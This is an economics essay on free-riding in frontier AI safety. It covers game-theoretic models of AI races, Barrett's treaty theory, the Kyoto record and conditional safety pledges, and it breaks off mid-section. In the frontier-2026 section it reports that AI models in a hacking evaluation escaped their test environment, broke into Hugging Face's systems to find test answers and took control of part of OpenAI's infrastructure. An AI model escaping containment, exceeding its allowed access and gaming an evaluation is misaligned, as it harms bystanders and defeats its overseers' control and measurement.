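# Conditional commitments and clubs as remedies for free-riding on frontier AI safety

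## Free-riding, and why voluntary agreements stay small

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are among the most capable in the world. These frontier developers spend time and money on safety. They test models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and sometimes hold one back. Each developer pays for its own safety work, but much of the benefit goes to others, including rivals, and a company that skips the work still enjoys whatever protection the others provide. Economists call it free-riding when someone benefits from others' effort without contributing to it. States can free-ride on one another in the same way.

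Climate and trade diplomats have tried several remedies for free-riding over the decades. A state can make a conditional pledge, promising to do more if others do more. A group of states can sign a treaty that binds nobody until enough of them have joined. Members of an agreement can reserve some of its benefits for themselves, as a club does, or penalise those who stay outside. Whether any of these remedies could spread safety practices among AI companies and governments depends first on how much rivals cooperate without them. Economists have a fairly exact answer to that question, and they expect little cooperation.

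### What is public about AI safety, and what is private

A public good does not shrink with use, and nobody can be kept from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples. A club good, such as a satellite network, does not shrink with use either, but its owners can keep non-members out. A common good, such as ocean fish stocks, is open to all but shrinks with use. An oil reserve is a private good.

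AI safety is a mix of public, club and private goods. Avoided catastrophe is the clearest public good. If one developer's precautions prevent a disaster that would have crossed borders, they also protect the staff of rivals that took no precautions. Published methods are nearly as clear an example, because once a laboratory publishes a way of testing a model, every other laboratory can use it at no loss to the first. An unpublished method is a club good while it stays secret, since its owner can share it with chosen partners only. Blomquist and colleagues expect such secrets to leak into general practice eventually, in a field where researchers have mostly posted their papers and code openly. Computing power, research money and skilled people are private goods, because when one organization has them, another goes without.

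A developer also gains directly from its own safety work, because its products fail less often and its systems are less likely to come to harm. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that shifting resources into safety would be "selfishly good for the individual labs", all of which spend far too little on it. If that is right, part of the shortfall is a business mistake that companies could fix without an agreement among rivals. Free-riding explains the rest, which is safety spending that would be worth its cost to the world as a whole but not to the developer funding it.

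Preparation for failure probably makes up a large share of the rest. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) found that developers do much less to limit the damage once prevention has failed than they do on testing and usage rules. Such preparation benefits everyone who might suffer from an accident, but the burden falls on the few who must slow development, narrow a release or pay for standby capacity that may never be used. Mengesha adds that companies also have a largely non-financial reason to avoid it, because writing down in advance what they will do in an emergency leaves them less flexibility with regulators and competitors.

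Some safety techniques also make AI models more capable, and some work only with very capable models. Sharing them may give a rival an advantage, a problem with no close parallel in clean air, so a state or company has a reason to withhold even tools that would make everyone safer, itself included, if they spread. Blomquist and colleagues therefore distinguish the public good, a world in which AI systems are safe, from the tools that help provide it, many of which their owners can and do keep to themselves.

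### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

How hard it is to get rivals to contribute to a public good depends on what each would do if it could count on the others to contribute. In the tables, two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or to race. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and A's payoff is listed first.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
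| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from care and 2 from racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because A gains 1 by racing whether it expects B to be careful or to race.

The remedy has to change the payoffs. In the simplest version, from a paper by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, both parties accept a penalty of 2 for the uncooperative choice. In the table above, racing against a careful rival then yields 2 instead of 4, and racing against a racer yields 0 instead of 2, so being careful is the better choice in both cases. But somebody must collect the penalty. National courts can enforce a contract between two firms (unless it is an illegal cartel), but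 no court can do the same to a state, which may decline to appear before the International Court of Justice or ignore its ruling. A treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it in its own interest to stay in and keep its word.

Assurance game:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The assurance game is also known as the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The 3 and the 4 have changed places from the dilemma, so each company now does better under mutual care than by racing against a careful rival, perhaps because a disaster at either company would ruin both. The game has two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will be careful with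 probability p, care is worth 1 + 3p to A and racing is worth 2 + p, so A chooses care when p is above one half. Inspections, open books or a record of past conduct can therefore be enough without a penalty, if they raise p above that level.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), the economist Scott Barrett accepted that many international problems are coordination games, but argued that climate change, ozone depletion and the harvesting of migratory fish have the prisoner's dilemma at their core. He was objecting to the inference, common among people who see a problem as one of coordination, that it will more or less solve itself. The two games can also occur together. If a treaty's members impose trade sanctions on outsiders, joining becomes the best choice once enough others have joined, as in an assurance game, but supplying the public good remains a prisoner's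 dilemma. Much of treaty design consists of adding an assurance game of this kind to an underlying prisoner's dilemma.

Rivals also meet more than once, which should make cooperation easier. In theory, patient players can sustain any outcome in a repeated dilemma by threatening to punish cheating later. Barrett replies that punishing usually hurts the punishers too, and that real parties can renegotiate and agree to drop the matter. Once the theory allows for renegotiation, two players can still hold each other to full cooperation, but three or more may not be able to.

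### Five players and one public good

A five-player game illustrates how much a group can achieve without a court to enforce its agreements. Each player decides whether to contribute to a public good. A contributor gives up 1, and every player, including the contributor, gains 0.4. A lone contributor ends with 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so nobody contributes alone. If all five contribute, each gives up 1, gains 5 × 0.4 = 2 and ends with 1.

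Players may now form a coalition, whose members do whatever is best for them as a group. In a coalition of k players, each contribution takes 1 from the contributor and gives the members 0.4k in total. Contributing is worthwhile when 0.4k is greater than 1, which requires at least three members. In a coalition of two, each contribution would return only 0.8, so the members contribute nothing.

| Coalition members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All five together |
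|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | – | 5.0 |

A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The full coalition of five is unstable because a player who leaves while the other four keep contributing raises their payoff from 1.0 to 1.6. A coalition of four is also unstable, since leaving raises a member's payoff from 0.6 to 1.2. A coalition of three is stable. If one member leaves, the remaining two stop contributing, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.2 to 0. An outsider who joins would drop from 1.2 to 0.6. Three players therefore cooperate for 0.2 each while the other two get 1.2 each, although all five would get 1.0 if everyone cooperated.

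Each of the three members stays because it is pivotal, meaning that the agreement would collapse without it. The only reason there is no fourth member is that a fourth would not be pivotal.

The stable coalition shrinks as the benefit per contribution grows, which most people find backward. If the benefit rises from 0.4 to 0.6, two members already gain by contributing, so the stable coalition shrinks to two. If it falls to 0.22, even four members would each contribute 1 and get back only 0.88. All five must then join for any of them to gain, and they do, but each gains only 0.1. The dilemma disappears only if a contributor's own return exceeds what it puts in. Blomquist and colleagues raise this possibility for the great powers, which might pay for some AI safety out of self-interest whatever anyone else does.

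The arithmetic does not determine which three players cooperate. Ten trios are possible, and every player would rather be outside whichever one forms. The FAO paper notes that its treaty model has the same weakness, but that real differences between countries reduce the problem because those with most to gain are the natural first members.

### Barrett's result on treaties

Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups mostly fail to provide collective goods. In the passage that Heinrich and Keser quote, he explains that each member benefits too little to make contributing worthwhile. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) turned this argument into a theory of treaties. It presents two models, one in which countries decide once and one in which they interact indefinitely and can renegotiate. In both, when many countries share a resource, a self-enforcing treaty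 achieves little more than having no treaty.

The FAO paper works through a simple version of the one-off model in which all countries are identical. Each country gains w for every unit of pollution that any country abates. Abating q units costs a country cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Countries outside the treaty maximise their own benefit and abate w/c each. The n signatories maximise their joint benefit and abate nw/c each. Countries can join or leave freely, and the treaty has no side payments, trade measures or links to other issues.

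With ten countries, w = 10 and c = 0.25, each country abates 40 units without a treaty and ends with a net benefit of 3,800. If two countries sign, they get 4,000 each and the outsiders get 4,600. A third country would also get 4,600 as a member, so it loses nothing by joining and is assumed to join. A fourth would get 5,600 as a member but 6,200 as an outsider, so it stays out. The treaty therefore stops at three members, and would do so even with fifty or two hundred countries.

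As in the five-player example, the remaining members' response deters a departure. When one of three signatories leaves, the other two cut their abatement from 120 units to 80. This threat is believable because cutting is in their own interest, but it is too mild to hold a larger group together. Total net benefit is 38,000 without a treaty, 57,200 with one and 200,000 under full cooperation, so the treaty captures about 12 per cent of the possible gain. With a hundred countries, the same formulas give roughly 0.1 per cent.

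The figure of three members is less certain than the pessimistic conclusion about cooperation. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable treaty can have no members, two, or everybody. But large treaties form only where the gap between cooperating and not cooperating is very small, as with the five players at 0.22. Barrett argued in 1999 that cooperation is often hardest to get when there is most to gain from it, because the temptation to free-ride is then strongest and only a stiff penalty would deter it.

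Laboratory experiments partly support this pessimism. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few people joined a coalition whose members had to serve the group's full interest, largely as theory predicts. Easier terms did not attract more members, although they were expected to. Contributions rose substantially when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all. Burger and Kolstad reported that their strongest result contradicted the prediction that coalitions shrink as the benefit grows. In *Voluntary Partnerships for Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, partners gave less than the theory requires and outsiders gave more, but contributions still improved over the rounds. Laboratory players risk small sums and face no voters or shareholders, so the higher contributions may not carry over to states.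 The finding about procedure is more likely to carry over, since negotiators can copy a rule.

### What happened under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol is an obvious test of these arguments. Governments adopted it in 1997, and it took effect only after enough of them had ratified it. It limited the greenhouse gas emissions of 38 industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012, and its record appears to refute Barrett. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found from the final data that 36 of the 38 countries took full part. Only nine of the 36, including Japan, Spain and Austria, emitted more than their limit. They made up the difference by buying units from elsewhere, as the rules allowed, so all 36 complied.

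Two countries are missing from the Kyoto Protocol's perfect compliance record. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, but its emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its target, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), and it withdrew in 2012. A treaty binds only its members, so perfect compliance among those that stayed shows little if countries that would have failed were free to leave.

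Staying also required little effort. Together, the countries in Shishlov and colleagues' study emitted 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year less than their joint limit allowed. The researchers attribute 2.2 billion tonnes of that to "hot air", spare allowances held by former Eastern bloc countries whose heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. Russia's limit, for instance, was its base-year level, and by 2005 its emissions were already 29 per cent lower. Barrett pointed out that China and India joined because membership required no cuts from them.

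Shishlov and colleagues judge the treaty more favourably, with some reason. Even without hot air, the group would have emitted slightly less than its limit, and the participation of the United States and Canada would have used up only about 1 billion tonnes of the surplus. They did not measure how much of the result came from national climate policies, so we cannot tell from their figures what Kyoto itself achieved. Before the results were in, Barrett had listed Spain, New Zealand and Japan as countries in danger of missing their targets, but all three complied. Barrett had also warned that countries could comply by buying hot air, without reducing world emissions below business as usual.

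The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for exceeding an emissions limit was weak. A country that did so had to make up the excess plus 30 per cent in the following period. But its limit for that period required its consent, so it could hold out for a generous one, or fail again and carry the debt forward. Barrett called such punishments self-inflicted. Japan, Russia and Canada took no part in the following period, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash*. The UNFCCC, the United Nations climate body, reports that the amendment setting new targets through 2020 entered into force on 31 December 2020.

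The theory was wrong to predict that few countries would join, but largely right about how little they would commit to. Barrett had allowed for this in 1999. Countries can negotiate by consensus until all of them join, but they then free-ride by promising too little. Kyoto was small mostly in content rather than in membership. Almost every state belongs to the older Framework Convention on Climate Change, which has a perfect compliance record but requires no emission cuts. World carbon dioxide emissions grew by 32 per cent from 1988 to 2004, the period in which countries negotiated both treaties.

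### The AI frontier in July 2026

In July 2026 an accident at OpenAI harmed a bystander, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of several models, with some of the usual safeguards off, in a test environment without direct internet access. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible and described "an unprecedented cyber incident".

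OpenAI bore some of the damage itself, since the models had also gained control of part of its research infrastructure, and outsiders bore the rest. By the public-goods argument, a company that weighs only its own losses will guard against such an event less carefully than it would if it also had to count Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the event a "warning shot" and adds that the risks extend beyond OpenAI and need the whole industry's attention.

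A week after the disclosure, employees of the rival companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing, but not necessarily stopping, the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that society may need the option to buy time, and that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

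According to thezvi, 1,224 people had signed by the following day; the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the text as companies. Most employees still did not sign. Thezvi reproduces an early count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that put the signatories at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI seems to have signed.

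Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* may well have the right game, but the statement does not establish it. In both tables above, mutual care beats mutual racing and a developer that is careful alone does worst, so the signatories would have had reason to sign in either game. The games differ in whether a company would still race if it were sure that its rivals had slowed down, and the signatories did not say. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the companies want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. The difference between the games matters here because verification might be enough by itself in an assurance game, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would only tell the careful developers that somebody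 was cheating.

OpenAI did slow down alone that summer. After the incident, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". So competitive pressure does not rule out every unilateral step. But OpenAI paused after a break-in had reached its own systems, when it had an unusually large private stake in safety. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what a company would give up to prevent harm that falls only on others.

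## When rival developers slow down without an agreement

OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026 after a break-in reached its own systems. A developer might also hold back before anything goes wrong, for an equally selfish reason, since a disaster that ended the industry would end its own profits too. Economists and computer scientists have modeled AI races mathematically to work out when that motive is strong enough to slow down rivals that have no agreement. Their results are the baseline for judging every remedy, because a pledge or a club is worth having only if it makes developers more careful than they would be anyway.

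### A race with only one decision

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams that each decide just once how careful to be. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

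Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth se to it, where e is the level of enmity. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, so it also adds ε/n to its chance of causing a disaster. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), which makes the probability of disaster 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity therefore raise the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because capability then matters more to who wins and reducing safety helps a team less.

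What the teams know about each other matters too, and in a surprising direction. With μ = 2, so that capabilities can differ by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
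| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. If it leads by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the highest level at which the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting corners to overtake it. This level is very low in a close race.

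Armstrong and colleagues found that full openness, though usually riskier than private knowledge, can be safer when capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams and μ and e both at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent under openness and 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability. The risk is lowest, at 50 per cent, when teams don't know even their own capability. More teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak, reckless team is then unlikely to win.

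*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the finding about the number of firms with a newer model. In it, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Splitting the same total resources among more firms moves a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, each one races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. A chief executive can therefore be sincere in warning of disaster while spending billions on the race.

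### A race in which rivals can respond

Real developers choose again every month, and they watch each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at a rate λ, called the hazard, and permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard is constant in the simplest case, but it can also rise with the frontier's distance above the threshold.

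Until a disaster occurs, a firm's profits grow at rate α when it advances at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival does the same. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. They discount future profits at rate r. In this model, pacing means moving at speed g, which keeps a firm level with the safety threshold and is the fastest it can progress without risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers and a year as the unit of time, that α − β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.25. If both firms pace, their profits grow by g(α − β), or 10 per cent a year, and the profit stream is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.15, or about 6.7 times current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow by 20 per cent a year, but the hazard λ reduces their value in the same way as a higher discount rate, so the stream is worth 1/(r − α + β + λ) times current yearly profit.

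| Hazard λ | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 4 |

Joint pacing beats joint racing once λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.1 here. This compares what the firms would get if they moved together. It does not settle what each would do on its own, which depends on how it expects the other to react. Fudenberg and Koh worked out the equilibria, first for firms that look only at current positions and not at past conduct:

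| Constant hazard λ | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the same as in the joint comparison because either firm can guarantee itself the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. A firm that starts level and always races can never fall behind, so it faces the same hazard as under joint racing and earns at least as much. If joint racing is worth more than pacing, neither firm will accept pacing.

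The upper cutoff comes from the choice facing a leading firm that is level with the safety threshold and whose rival will race no matter what. By racing instead of pacing, the leader adds (1 − g)α to the yearly growth of its profits and takes on the hazard λ. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally either way, so β doesn't affect the choice. When λ is greater than (1 − g)α, the leader prefers to pace for a while even against this rival, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

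The upper cutoff therefore depends on α itself, not only on α − β. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the cutoff is 0.25, and at a hazard of 0.2 the firms may end up racing or pacing. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the cutoff falls to 0.15, and at the same hazard the firms can only end up pacing. The joint values are 6.7 and 4 in both cases.

A pledge is most promising in the middle region, where both firms prefer pacing but each will race if it expects the other to, as in an assurance game. A public promise that changes those expectations could be enough to make both pace, even without a penalty. Two chief executives have described their position in roughly these terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too.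 He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. Such remarks are easy to make, but a company that wanted to race whatever its rivals did would have had less reason to make them.

When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms gain nothing from a pact because both do better by racing. Neither is free-riding on the other, and the people who lose are outside the industry. At a hazard of 0.05, joint racing is worth 10 to each firm and brings a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. At 0.2, the same firms could settle on pacing, which carries no risk. A partial safety improvement that cut the hazard from 0.2 to 0.05 could therefore make a disaster more likely, because the firms would then prefer to race. This happens because the model counts only the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if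 firms also cared about the harm to society.

Faster safety research favors pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, with α at 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.125, so at a hazard of 0.2 pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

Whether firms slow down also depends on where they start. If both are already above the threshold, they would first have to pause until safety catches up, earning flat profits while the danger continues. In the worked case with a hazard of 0.2, waiting is worth more than racing only if it takes less than about two years. If the wait would be longer, the firms race on, although they would have paced from a level start. When one firm trails the other, in equilibrium the laggard races to catch up, while the leader may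 wait for it.

Other assumptions give a similar pattern. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a race in which unsafe work endangers only the company that does it. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, the race lasts nine rounds on average, and a company that fails the final risk draw loses everything it has earned. If each company must be always safe or always unsafe, both are unsafe when constant unsafe work carries a risk of ruin below 51.5 per cent, and both are safe when the risk exceeds 92.1 per cent. In between, either outcome is stable. The experiment's main behavioural finding is that falling behind drives unsafe development, which fits the laggard's strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

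### Hidden progress

So far, the analysis has assumed that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. In practice, companies train and use AI models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a lag, L, before a new capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. Even if the rival then races too, the firm that cheated keeps its lead and earns more until a disaster occurs.

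Pacing fails below the lower cutoff and survives above the upper one, whatever the lag. Between the two, it survives only if the lag is short enough. In the worked case, with α at 0.5 and a hazard of 0.2, the formula gives a limit of almost six years, far longer than any developer keeps a model to itself. At a hazard of 0.12, the limit is about eleven months, because pacing is then only slightly better than racing and a modest head start is enough to tempt a firm to race. If the lag is longer than that, both firms would rather pace but neither can risk it, so secrecy turns an assurance game into something close to a prisoner's dilemma.

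The five-player example shows the same effect with less algebra. In a repeated version of the game, players value each round at δ times the round before, and all five contribute until they see someone stop. After that, nobody contributes again. A player who stops gets 1.6 a round instead of 1.0 until the others notice, and 0 after that. If the others notice after one round, stopping is no better than contributing as long as δ is at least 0.375. If they take four rounds to notice, δ must be at least 0.78. The threat to stop contributing has the weakness that Barrett saw in treaties, since players who catch a cheat may prefer to forgive and start again.

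Armstrong and colleagues concluded that knowledge about rivals makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh concluded that it makes restraint possible. They reached different conclusions because their models let a firm use that knowledge in different ways. In the 2013 model, a team learns how strong its rivals are, chooses its precautions once, and cannot respond to what they do. It can use the information only to work out how much risk it must take to win. In the 2026 model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and the expectation of that response deters the rival. Frontier developers release one AI system after another, so the 2026 model is closer to their situation. The 2013 model could become the better guide near the end of a race, if one company came to believe that its next system would decide the outcome.

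Even when firms can respond, more transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that cannot restart once they stop and that suspect their rival may never stop. In their numerical example, each firm sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Both firms can still stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to arrive, because waiting for confirmation is too dangerous. If news takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm does better to keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops and disaster is certain. Stopping first is worthwhile only if news arrives faster still, because a willing rival will then quickly follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where trust is very low. This danger is probably smaller for temporary slowdowns, because firms that can resume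 work have less to lose by stopping first.

### What one careful developer can achieve

A developer that cares about safety might slow down in the hope that others will follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found some support for this. If one firm can credibly commit to caution, its rivals respond by slowing down too, and all of them can end up better off, though the question is how much the rivals slow down.

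Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for what happens when one laboratory slows down alone. Three laboratories each devote a fixed share of their computing power to making models more capable. They compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives first, and a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the stakes of all three. Drawing on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan assumes that at full speed the step from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff, the same step would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 per cent. If one laboratory adopted that restraint alone, the other two would cut research from 50 to 35 per cent of their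 computing power, but the risk would fall only to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction achieved by the common rule.

When one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals may not follow. In Gan's model, they slow down a little if the prize for winning is large compared with what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if the prize is relatively small. Setting an example is therefore a gamble, although even in the calibrated case it reduces the risk considerably.

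Gan also tried requiring more safety work without limiting speed. When all three laboratories spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety instead of 5, they race harder, so the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would reduce it to 4 per cent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Because the accord does not limit speed, Gan concludes, each company gains as much as before from going faster.

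All these figures depend on the assumed danger. When Gan repeated the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25 per cent, the common rule lowered the risk to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. At the original, higher risk, the prize for coming first explains about two thirds of the gap between racing and the common rule, but at the lower risk most of the gap comes from each laboratory's disregard for the harm its speed does to the others. Reducing the prize, for instance by sharing the winnings, would therefore do less at the lower risk.

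### Voluntary pledges backed by punishment

A developer that commits to caution on its own can only hope that its rivals will respond. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) studied pledges that rivals make to each other. In their model, two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. Safe work costs money and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work is free and proceeds at a higher speed, s, but the developer risks losing everything it has gained. The researchers computed which strategies become common in a population of 100 players who copy strategies that have done well, with an occasional random change, rather than calculating their best move.

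If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the outcome depends on the risk of ruin. Below 33 per cent, unsafe work spreads and the developers as a group benefit. Above 78 per cent, safe work spreads without intervention. Between these thresholds, everyone would be better off if all developers worked safely, but unsafe work takes over. Punishing all unsafe work can correct this, but it also suppresses unsafe work in the low-risk range, where the group would benefit from it. A regulator could avoid that by punishing unsafe work only in the middle range, but it would need to know the risk in advance, which is hard with a new technology.

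Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to pledge. The pledge takes effect only if both sides make it, and only a developer that breaks it is punished, by being slowed down. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful strategy is to pledge, keep the pledge if the partner also makes it, punish a partner that cheats, and work unsafely against anyone who declines. Refusing to pledge then brings no advantage, because the refuser has no careful opponent to overtake. At low risk most developers decline the pledge and work unsafely, while at high risk most work safely without one.

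The result depends on punishment. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers start to pledge and then break their word. An outside institution can punish cheats instead, with similar results and without slowing the cheat's partner. The model therefore supports pledges mainly when someone enforces them.

The case against regulating everyone is weaker than it looks, though, because the model assumes that an accident ruins only the developer that took the risk. If an accident also harmed bystanders, as the break-in at Hugging Face did, unsafe work could be good for the developers and bad for everyone else, and the right to opt out would protect the developers rather than the people harmed. The model also assumes that cheating comes to light in time for the partner or institution to punish it.

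### What the models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. Gan also fixes the share of effort that goes into safety, or varies it for all developers at once. Their models therefore describe free-riding on restraint but not on safety research. If progress on safety depends on the developers' own spending, each will be tempted to leave that spending to its rivals, and the threshold's growth rate, g, will be lower than it could be. Pacing would then be slower and harder to sustain.

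Most of the models also have two or three identical players. Real frontier developers differ greatly in size and wealth, they operate in countries whose governments distrust each other, and new competitors can enter. A company with a comfortable lead can survive a pause that would ruin the company in fourth place. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China, but governments have aims besides profit and may fear a rival's victory more than a company would.

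Perhaps the most serious omission in Fudenberg and Koh's model is disagreement about the danger. Its firms know the hazard and the safety threshold, and they know that their rival agrees. Real developers neither know these things nor agree on them. In the worked case, a company that puts the hazard at 0.05 prefers joint racing, while one that puts it at 0.2 prefers joint pacing. If the worried company promised to slow down on condition that its rival did too, the less worried rival would still have no reason to accept.

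## Pledges to do more if others do

A conditional pledge lowers the payoff from refusing to contribute. In the five-player example, a player who refuses while the other four contribute no matter what gets 1.6 instead of 1.0. If each of the five instead promises to contribute only if all five do, one refusal stops the other four contributions, and the player who refuses gets 0 instead of 1.0.

The promise is also safe to make. Either all five players contribute and each gets 1.0, or the player who made the promise keeps its money, so it can never be the lone contributor with −0.6. This holds only if the promise is binding and everyone can see who has contributed. Otherwise a player could promise, let the others contribute, and get 1.6.

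Conditional pledges keep all five players together only if the other four would really hold back when one refuses. But those four still gain by contributing without the fifth, which is what made the coalition of five unstable.

### Promising more and threatening less

A government can announce a 20 per cent cut that rises to 30 if others act, or a 30 per cent cut that falls to 20 if they don't. The two pledges are identical on paper, and the effect of the condition depends on what the government would have done without it. If it would have cut 20 per cent anyway, the condition can only add effort, but if it would have cut 30 per cent, the condition is a reservation that can only reduce effort.

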